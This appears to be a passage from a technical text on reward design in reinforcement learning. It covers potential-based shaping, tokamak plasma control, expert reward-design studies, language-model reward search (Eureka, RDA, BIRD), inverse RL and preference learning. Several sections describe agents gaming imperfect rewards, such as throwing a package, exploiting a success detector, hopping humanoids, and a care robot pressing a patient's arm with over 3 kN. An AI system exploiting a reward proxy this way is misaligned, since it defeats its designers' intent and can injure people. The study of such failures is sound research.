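The theorem leaves the choice of potential open. An ideal potential would be the best future return available from each state. The right action would then always earn 0 and any other action would earn less, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so designers estimate them. In a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen reports an estimate of minus the distance divided by 0.8. For a robot arm, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest minus the distance to the object. Cipollone and colleagues first solve a coarse version of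 the task, for example one that records only which room a robot is in, and use its values as the potential for the full task. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) studies hints that an expert computes from a known solution and hints that the agent works out for itself.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof relies on the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishing. This does not happen automatically in a task that ends after a limited number of steps, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Suppose the designer does this at the goal, where the reward is 10, but forgets to do it at a stairwell beside the goal, where the potential is 19 and a fall also ends the episode. Without discounting, falling down the stairs then earns 9 more in total than reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based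 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short.

Setting the final potential to zero weakens the hint. Suppose two runs start five steps from the goal and fail. One ends one step away, having earned 4 in hints, and the other ends nine steps away, having lost 4. Setting the final potential to zero adds 1 to the first and 9 to the second, so both total 5 even though the first run came much closer. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep the final potential and train two learners on the same experience. The first learns from the reward with hints and chooses the actions, while the second learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy. They prove that the second learner still reaches an optimal policy, given enough experience and a suitable algorithm.

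Some designers revise the potential during training. The terms still cancel if each state's potential is the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. But many agents learn from stored experience, and according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, combining an old potential for one state with a newer one for the next breaks the cancellation.

Even a correct potential may not help an agent in the time available. Many agents keep an estimate of the future return for each action in each state, and these estimates need starting values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With starting values of 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took much longer to settle. With starting values of 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, trying even the right action lowers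 its estimate, so the agent has to try all the alternatives. If they start too low, trying a wrong action can raise its estimate, and the agent may keep repeating the first action it tried.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, which can compensate for poor starting Q-values.

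Discounting can also give individual hints the wrong sign. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent 5 m from the goal earns a small positive reward for moving away from it by less than about 5 cm. The total over a long run is still correct, but an agent early in training reacts to the individual rewards.

The benefit of potential-based shaping may be small on a machine with many joints. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale, which would save a designer some tuning.

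### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulation to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. An agent sets the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to produce a plasma with a given current, position and shape.

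An untrained agent would almost never earn a reward given only when the plasma closely matched its targets, so the researchers converted each error into a score between 0 and 1 that falls smoothly as the error grows. The agent could then improve its score even when the errors were large. The researchers combined the scores with formulas that give extra weight to the worst one. The trained agent ran on the real machine without further adjustment. In a test that changed the plasma's current, position and shape, the typical shape error was 0.75 cm, within the researchers' aim of 2 cm.

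Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, then changed the reward to make the controller more accurate. They call this reward shaping, but they changed the task reward itself instead of adding a potential-based term, so Ng's theorem does not apply. For an error $e$, the score is

$$r(e) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(e-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

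The score is 1 for any error up to $g$, the "good" value, and falls to 0.1 at $b$, the "bad" value. The original reward for shape used $g = 0.5$ cm and $b = 5$ cm, and the stricter one used $g = 0$ and $b = 2.5$ cm.

| Shape error | Score, original reward | Score, stricter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

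Under the original reward, the agent gains nothing by reducing an error below 0.5 cm. In simulations where the agent only had to hold the plasma's shape, a stricter reward cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. The researchers also tried tightening the reward gradually during training, but this did not significantly improve the results. They suspect that the agent's estimates of future reward could not adapt quickly enough to the changes.

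The stricter reward is nearly flat at large errors, so it offers little guidance to an agent that is far from its target. This didn't matter when the plasma started in the right shape. It did matter in a harder task, in which the agent had to create a "snowflake" plasma with two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma drops to zero, and bring them together. The simulated errors were:

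| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Stricter X-point reward from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 |
| Original reward, then the stricter one | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Original reward, then more training on it | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Agents that trained on the stricter reward from the start usually failed to form the snowflake at all. Agents that first learned the task with the forgiving reward could then use the stricter one to improve their precision. The last row shows that extra training alone does not explain the gain.

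The formula for combining scores made the strict reward even harder to learn from. With scores $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

With $\alpha = -5$ and equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.114, close to the lower score. If the agent raises the 0.9 to 1, the combined score drops to 0.110. The agent could therefore get no extra reward for improving the plasma's shape while its X-point score was low, even though that improvement might have helped it place the X-points.

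A later controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, uses the same kind of curve with looser values. According to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), the score falls from 1 when there is no error to 0.1 when the error is 8 cm, and training runs stop when the error exceeds 16 cm.

Tracey and colleagues found that greater accuracy in simulation did not always carry over to the real TCV. In the simple task, the stricter reward cut the simulated error from 0.35 to 0.18 cm compared with an otherwise up-to-date controller, but the error on the machine rose from 0.70 to 0.86 cm. The researchers suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise controller tolerated this less well. In the snowflake task, the X-point error fell from 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment to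 1.74 cm, but the controller lost the plasma after 0.58 seconds. These are single runs, so they are weak evidence about either reward, but they suggest that the simulator had become a bigger limit on accuracy than the reward.

### Learning from sparse success signals

A designer can also make success easier to find without adding hints to the reward, for example by starting some practice runs partway through the task. Tracey and colleagues did this when training an agent to take a plasma through several shapes. At first, the agent's score rose smoothly to about 80 out of 100, then levelled off until the agent discovered how to produce one difficult shape. The researchers then divided the task into three parts and started some simulations at the beginning of each. With this change, the agent reached 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40, and the controller worked normally on the real machine.

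Starting partway through the task can save the robot with ten choices a lot of time. If it starts after the fifth choice, choosing at random succeeds about once in $4^5$, or 1,024, attempts. Once it has learned the second half, it needs about as many attempts to get through the first half and reach the part it knows, for a total of roughly 2,000 instead of a million. But the designer has to be able to put the system into the middle of the task, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible in a real plant.

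An agent can also start from a policy that already works for a similar task. When Tracey and colleagues moved the target plasma down by 2 cm, an existing agent scored 97 out of 100 with no new training. With a 20 cm shift, it scored 34, and continuing its training appeared to work worse than training a new one from scratch.

Demonstrations give the agent examples of success from the start. A person might guide a robot arm through the task a few dozen times, and the agent would learn from recordings of this as well as from its own attempts. This requires someone or something that can already do the task. Degrave and colleagues considered using records of past TCV experiments, but doubted that they were varied enough, and few or none existed for new plasma shapes.

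Another method, hindsight relabelling, turns failed attempts into training examples. If a robot was supposed to put a block at one spot but left it 30 cm to the left, the software stores the attempt a second time as a success, with the block's final position as the goal. Because the agent receives the goal as an input, it can gradually learn to reach any spot, including the intended one. The method suits tasks in which the goals resemble one another. It helps much less when no failed attempt resembles success, as when a robot has to open a lock but never turns the key.

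On a real robot, even a sparse reward requires a way to recognise success. A designer can train a detector on camera images of finished and unfinished tasks and give the agent a reward of 1 when the detector registers success. A person can also watch the robot and take over when it gets stuck, so that its early training includes successful runs. Designers then don't have to write hints, but someone has to label images and correct the robot instead, and repeat much of that work for each new task.

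The detector is itself a proxy for success, and it makes errors. If it wrongly reports success in 1% of images, and these errors are independent, a failed run of 200 images has an 87% chance of earning a reward. Requiring three positive images in a row cuts this to about 0.02%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A detector that mistakes a shadow for the block may do so in every image, and an agent can then learn to earn its reward by casting the shadow.

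## Revising the reward by trial and error

Designers seldom get a reward right at the first attempt. Usually they write one, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change the reward and train again. For the room heater, an engineer might see the relay click on and off all day and add a penalty for switching. The next agent might then let the room swing between 16 and 24 °C to avoid the penalty, so the engineer adjusts the weights and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that this process is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

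Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. Most of them judged a reward function by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed one because learning had stalled, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. Designers therefore use trial and error to correct which behavior they reward and also to make learning easier, and a change made for one purpose can interfere with the other.

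### Rewards that suit only one learner

Each round of the loop tests a reward with one learning algorithm and one group of settings. Booth and colleagues asked whether a reward that does well in one test also does well in others. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat and the task metric counts the steps without hunger. In this version, an episode lasts 200 steps, a meal removes hunger for one step, and thirst returns with 10% probability at each step after a drink.

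A reward again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers picked each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped rewards that plainly favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward in each setting, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return of every action in every state. They ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training and compared the rankings.

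Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is the share of reward pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Settings compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
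| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

A coin toss would get 50% of the pairs right. The discount factor is part of the objective, so some disagreement in the first three rows is expected. The learning rate only sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, yet changing it disrupted the ranking about as much.

With only ten agents per reward, chance alone would pull these correlations towards zero. But the researchers retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and large differences remained. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 47 steps per episode without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 6 at 0.99.

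The reward that held up best across discount factors gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for being fed, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This is the task metric, rescaled and shifted. In the retests, it did at least as well at all three discount factors as the rewards that had appeared best, though another reward did better at the higher learning rate.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers tried 107 rewards with Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the first test, one reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. After thirty more runs, the scores were closer, at roughly 139,000 and 15,000.

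Revising the reward by trial and error affects research as well as engineering. If a team tunes a reward for its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that each team may tune as a setting of its learning algorithm.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

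The same researchers then watched 30 people design rewards for this grid. The participants came from four American research universities, were mostly doctoral students, and had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a bonus if the resulting agent ranked in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the remaining 18 worked on a four-by-four one.

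For each of the 12 placements of food and water, the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward directly, without the uncertainty of training, and compared how much the agent ate under that policy with the most it could have eaten. When food and water were on adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. At opposite corners only 47% did, so 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

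Many experts had also tuned their rewards to a particular learner. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted a version with much larger numbers, which scored 1,031. This test is strict because an expert may have been using a different algorithm from the one that favored the rejected reward. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms and included two more experts, 11 of 24 had rejected a clearly better reward.

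All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of the experts added hints to the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

### Why one expert's agent drinks for ever

One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. The resulting reward was:

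| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 |

As a ranking of situations, this is reasonable. But an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 at every step, or 60 in an episode. To earn the 1.0, it has to walk to the food and eventually walk back. In the hardest four-by-four layout, the food is nine steps away. A trip on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty goes like this on average:

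| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1.0) = −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

Twenty-nine steps of drinking earn 8.7. Most trips go worse than this one, because the agent has only a $0.9^9$, or 39%, chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty. Otherwise it has to turn back with nothing. Over all trips, fetching food earns an average of −0.08 per step. An agent that fetched food would be fed for about 45 steps of each episode and the drinking agent would never be fed, but the reward strongly favours drinking.

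Replacing the 0.3 with 0 would not fix the problem. Drinking would then earn nothing, but fetching food would earn −0.20 per step, because the agent would still lose more reward on the walk back than it gains from the meal. Another participant noticed this, remarking that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water. With the plain task metric, which is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry, fetching food earns 0.23 per step and drinking earns 0.

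A faulty reward can also pass a test in an easy layout. A third participant submitted −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 for the same four states. The average rewards per step are:

| Distance to food | Fetching food | Drinking for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 9 steps | 0.39 | 0.50 |

A designer who tested with the food nearby would see an agent eating well. The locations changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so an expert who tried only a few agents might never have seen the hard layout. This participant had even observed during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

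Booth and colleagues trace such errors to a habit of scoring how good each state is by itself, which they found in 83% of the experts. An agent adds these scores up, so the time it spends in each state matters as much as the score. Only 30% of the experts mentioned this. A potential-based bonus for quenching thirst would have avoided the problem.

The study covers one small artificial task in which the reward is four numbers and the task metric is known exactly. An hour is also less time than an engineer would spend on a real project. But a real project has many more numbers to set and often no exact metric to check them against, so there is little reason to expect designers to make fewer mistakes there.

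### Language models in the loop

Trial and error takes a lot of skilled labour, and researchers have handed much of it to language models. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eureka*. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4 in the original work, receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what an agent can observe and do. It does not receive any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
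2. The software trains an agent on each program that runs without errors.
3. It scores every agent by the task metric and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. It gives this reward back to the language model, with a record of how the task metric and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the process returns to step 2.

Each search lasts five rounds of 16 reward programs, so it tests up to 80 rewards, and the researchers ran five searches for each task. Sampling many programs at once makes it unlikely that bugs will ruin a whole round. If each program had an independent 50% chance of crashing, the chance that all 16 would crash would be one in 65,536.

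The record in step 4 helps the model decide what to change. A low score alone doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault, but if one term hardly changes during training, the agent is probably not learning from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. When the researchers withheld the figures for individual terms and supplied only the task metric, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 attempts, with revision between them, also did better than 32 first attempts.

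Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including walking machines and pairs of five-fingered hands. On 24 of them, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, even though the learning algorithm had been tuned for the human rewards. But Eureka also had an advantage, because each search could use the task metric dozens of times before a reward was chosen.

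Most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and some that performed much better correlated negatively. When the researchers started the search from a human reward rather than from scratch, the results improved on every task they tried, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. The participants in the hunger-and-thirst study fit this description, since they knew that food and water both mattered but got the numbers wrong.

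A search of this kind can keep a term that does not do what its name implies. One reward printed in the paper, for turning an object in a robot hand, includes an "angular velocity penalty" that applies when the object's speed $\omega$ is above 0.5:

$$\text{penalty} = e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

The penalty falls as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. An engineer who read only the term's name would expect it to rise. The paper presents the term as an example of how the model improves a reward. A term can help an agent learn for reasons that nobody intended, and a search that keeps whatever scores best does not screen out such terms.

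The task metric may also leave out something people care about. To train a simulated humanoid to run, the researchers replaced the automatic record with comments from a person who watched the agent and described what to correct. They then showed 20 people videos of this agent and the one from the best automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with the person's comments because its gait was steadier and looked safer, although it ran a little more slowly.

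### Replacing the benchmark score with a vision model

Eureka needs a task metric that a computer can calculate, and it optimizes that metric in any way the simulator allows. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that should walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards threw the package to the target instead. The metric counted this as a success, and the numbers returned to the language model didn't show how the package had moved.

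The RDA system uses a model that interprets both images and text. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the box, and writes several rewards with one term for each subtask. RDA trains an agent on each reward, records videos, and scores every subtask from 0 to 1 with a written explanation. It keeps the reward with the highest average score for the next round. The model then uses the explanations to revise the list of subtasks and the reward together. The search does not use the benchmark's own measure of success.

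In one round, the humanoid pushed the box with its chest. The vision model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and flagged the agent's use of its torso and forearms. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. With scores of 0.9 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, the agent now receives a tenth of the reward for moving the box, so pushing with its chest no longer earns much. Verma's gate for the language model's search terms works on the same principle.

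For the package task, the agent was already delivering the box reliably early in the search, but its behaviour scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. By the end it scored 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's human-written reward. The averages over all the tasks were:

| Tasks | Reward | Followed the instruction | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with a robot arm on a table | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
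| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Human, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 with a humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| | Human, dense | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Watching the agent made little difference on the table-top tasks, where there are fewer odd ways to succeed, but it mattered more for the humanoid. In a separate test on one task of each kind, adding the video analysis to a Eureka-style search raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82.

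The scores for following the instruction come from another vision model, GPT-4.1, while GPT-5 guided the search. Two models from the same company could easily overlook the same faults, so these scores are weaker evidence than ratings by people would be. Lee and colleagues also report that better judging did not fix a failure in a basketball task, where the agent earned so much reward from catching the ball that it hardly explored throwing it.

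*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to this kind of search. The system stores each reward with its agent's behaviour and the purpose of the change, so the model can return to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. On three tasks, removing this memory cut the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80 out of 5. When people compared behaviours, they preferred ROOT's in only 51% to 63% of comparisons. A trotting policy trained in simulation kept its diagonal gait on a real four-legged robot.

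The same experiments show that a panel of vision models can be badly wrong. The panel gave a rival method 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, although simulator measurements showed a gait accuracy of 0%. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings alone cannot establish correct coordination, and they report them alongside measurements and human preferences.

### Comparing the automated methods

Researchers usually test each new method of this kind on their own tasks, with their own language models and learning algorithms, so it is hard to tell which ideas help. In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh released a benchmark called BIRD to compare these methods under equal conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes each method as a list of choices at five stages: writing rewards, screening them, training agents, evaluating them and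 selecting which rewards to revise. Methods that make the same choice use the same code for it, so accidental differences in programming do not affect the comparison.

The researchers implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Most searches tested eight rewards in each of five rounds, training 40 agents in total. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and creates new rewards by altering and combining the best, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. RDA did best on the fourth, the humanoid tasks. The other four methods were hard to tell apart. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

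They next took 30 individual design choices and switched each one on in up to three methods, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- **Choosing when to stop:** evaluate the version of the agent that earned the most of its own reward during training, instead of the final version.
- **Summarised feedback:** give the language model a summary of the results.
- **Task success as the score:** rank rewards by whether their agents complete the task.
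- **A short memory:** show the model the last four turns of its work.

Several more elaborate ideas, including some of the researchers' own, made no reliable difference. One variant screened rewards before training by checking whether they scored an expert's behaviour above random behaviour. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it saved no work.

To see how far simple choices could go, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The best one ranked above every published method except REvolve, although its search never used the benchmark score. A second version, which used a measured signal to rank its rewards, came first overall. Excluding the development tasks did not change either ranking.

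Successive rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own rewards, on a distance measure that ignores potential-based shaping. Being closer to the benchmarks' rewards also did not predict a better agent. This fits the results of Singh and colleagues, whose best rewards also differed from the measure of success.

These results show that a computer can do much of the search for a reward that an agent can learn from, given a simulator and a way to score the result. The simulator is essential because most of the training runs lasted a million steps. At three minutes per step, one such run would take almost six years on the real Darmstadt heating network, and a search needs 40 runs.

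### Judging the behaviour

To check whether high scores reflected the intended behaviour, two of the benchmark's authors watched 257 video clips of trained agents without knowing which method had trained each one. They rated how fully each agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 1 in the last column would mean that the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order.

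| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Human ratings and benchmark scores agreed well for the robot arm, where anyone can see whether a drawer is open. The correlation was weakest for the care robot and the humanoid, for different reasons. People rated the care robot too highly because its arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the video did not show whether the tool was touching the right place. For the humanoid, the benchmark scores were too high because the reward counts forward speed and posture, and the raters did not regard much of the rewarded movement as walking or crawling.

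Nine of the 67 humanoid clips showed policies that earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is the reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The reference reward is therefore at fault, and a better search for rewards would only exploit that fault more thoroughly.

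In the most alarming case, a care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate measure in the same benchmark that was meant to reflect human preferences.

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper. On the few clips both rated, their scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but 0.54 for naturalness, so their average is an unreliable guide to how natural a robot arm's movement looks. The humanoid result is clearer because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

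A vision model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's for poor policies, and slightly closer for middling ones. For the best policies, its average error rose to about 0.42 on the same scale, compared with about 0.23 for people. A method like RDA relies on such ratings to choose between rewards, so they become less useful as its agents improve. The model also scored some clips that did not show the relevant part of the task. People noticed the problem, and the researchers filmed those clips again.

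They recommend giving a vision model the measurements it needs along with the video, such as a humanoid's speed when its task is to run. For the scratching robot, this would mean the contact force. Somebody has to think of recording that force and decide how much a patient should have to bear.

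## Inferring the reward from people

People can often do a task well, or recognise when a machine does it well, without being able to write a reward function for it. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the reward from what people do, which of two behaviours they prefer, or an imperfect reward that a designer has already written. Language models can write rewards, as in Eureka, but such evidence is still needed because somebody has to judge the results.

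### Kalman's inverse problem

An engineer who uses LQR chooses the weights and computes the controller. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem by asking which weights, if any, would make a given controller optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied Kalman's question to models of human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They hoped to calculate what a person was trying to achieve from how the person moved the controls.

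In their simplest case, an error $x$ shrinks by itself at a rate $a$, and the operator pushes against it with a force proportional to its size:

$$\dot{x} = -ax + u, \qquad u = -Kx$$

If squared effort has a weight of 1, this behaviour minimises the integral of $Qx^2 + u^2$ with

$$Q = K(K + 2a)$$

For example, if $a = 1$ and $K = 2$, then $Q$ is 8, so the operator acts as if squared error mattered eight times as much as squared effort.

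For some published models of human operators, the calculation produced negative weights, as if the person wanted a larger error. The one-variable formula can also give a negative weight. Suppose the error grows by itself, with $a = -1$, and the operator responds with $K = 1.5$. That response is enough to shrink the error, but $Q$ is −0.75, and no cost that penalises error would lead to such a weak response. Obermayer and Muckler, who had data from only a few people, suggested that the operators might have reacted to quantities missing from the models, or might have minimised something other than squared error.

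In *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, Palan, Barratt and colleagues (2020) put Kalman's question to practical use in learning a controller from a few noisy examples of an expert at work. In a simulated system with four state variables, a controller that simply imitated the examples was sometimes unstable. When the researchers also required the controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost, it was stable in every run. An engineer can use this method without knowing the expert's true weights.

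### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Palan and colleagues warn that the weights are not unique, even apart from their overall scale. The one-kilogram cart shows why. Suppose an observer finds that its controller has a gain of 1 on position and 2 on velocity. That controller is optimal for the following cost with any value of $q$ between −1.4 and 1.4:

$$\int_0^\infty \left(x_1^2 + 2q\,x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2 + u^2\right) dt$$

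Velocity $x_2$ is the rate of change of position $x_1$, so the term with $q$ adds up to $-q\,x_1(0)^2$ for any controller that brings the cart to its target. This total depends only on where the cart started, so the term works like a potential-based bonus, and an observer cannot infer it by watching the cart. Obermayer and Muckler got a single answer only by assuming that such terms were zero.

Ng and Russell brought the problem to reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally, or nearly so. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour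 is optimal, and the expert may never face a choice that would distinguish two candidate rewards. For example, if an operator always keeps a tank below 85 °C, an observer can't tell whether 90 °C would be a nuisance or a disaster.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. It can do harm if the agent is later used in a new environment where those rewards lead to different actions.

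Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied experts who choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. They showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity about which reward the expert is pursuing. An engineer who wants a reward for year-round use would therefore learn more from recording an operator in both summer and winter than from collecting twice as many summer records.

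An agent can also copy an expert's performance without finding the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known attributes, which for a driver might be speed, distance from the lane centre and closeness to other cars. If the learner's average total for every attribute matches the expert's, its return matches too, whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert. But the engineer still has to list the attributes, and the method aims only to match the expert.

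### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is too hard for a person to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short video clips instead. A neural network $\hat r$ estimates the reward at each step, and the total for a clip predicts which one the person will prefer:

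$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}, \qquad \hat R = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is what it does. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few careless answers would not distort the estimate.

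Training consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent practises and learns to earn as much of the estimated reward as it can.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which is better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The software adjusts the estimated reward to fit all the answers so far.

The software keeps three versions of the reward estimate and asks people about the clips on which the versions differ most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random.

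With 700 comparisons, agents on eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the real score with a similar algorithm, because people in effect shaped the reward by giving credit for progress towards overtaking.

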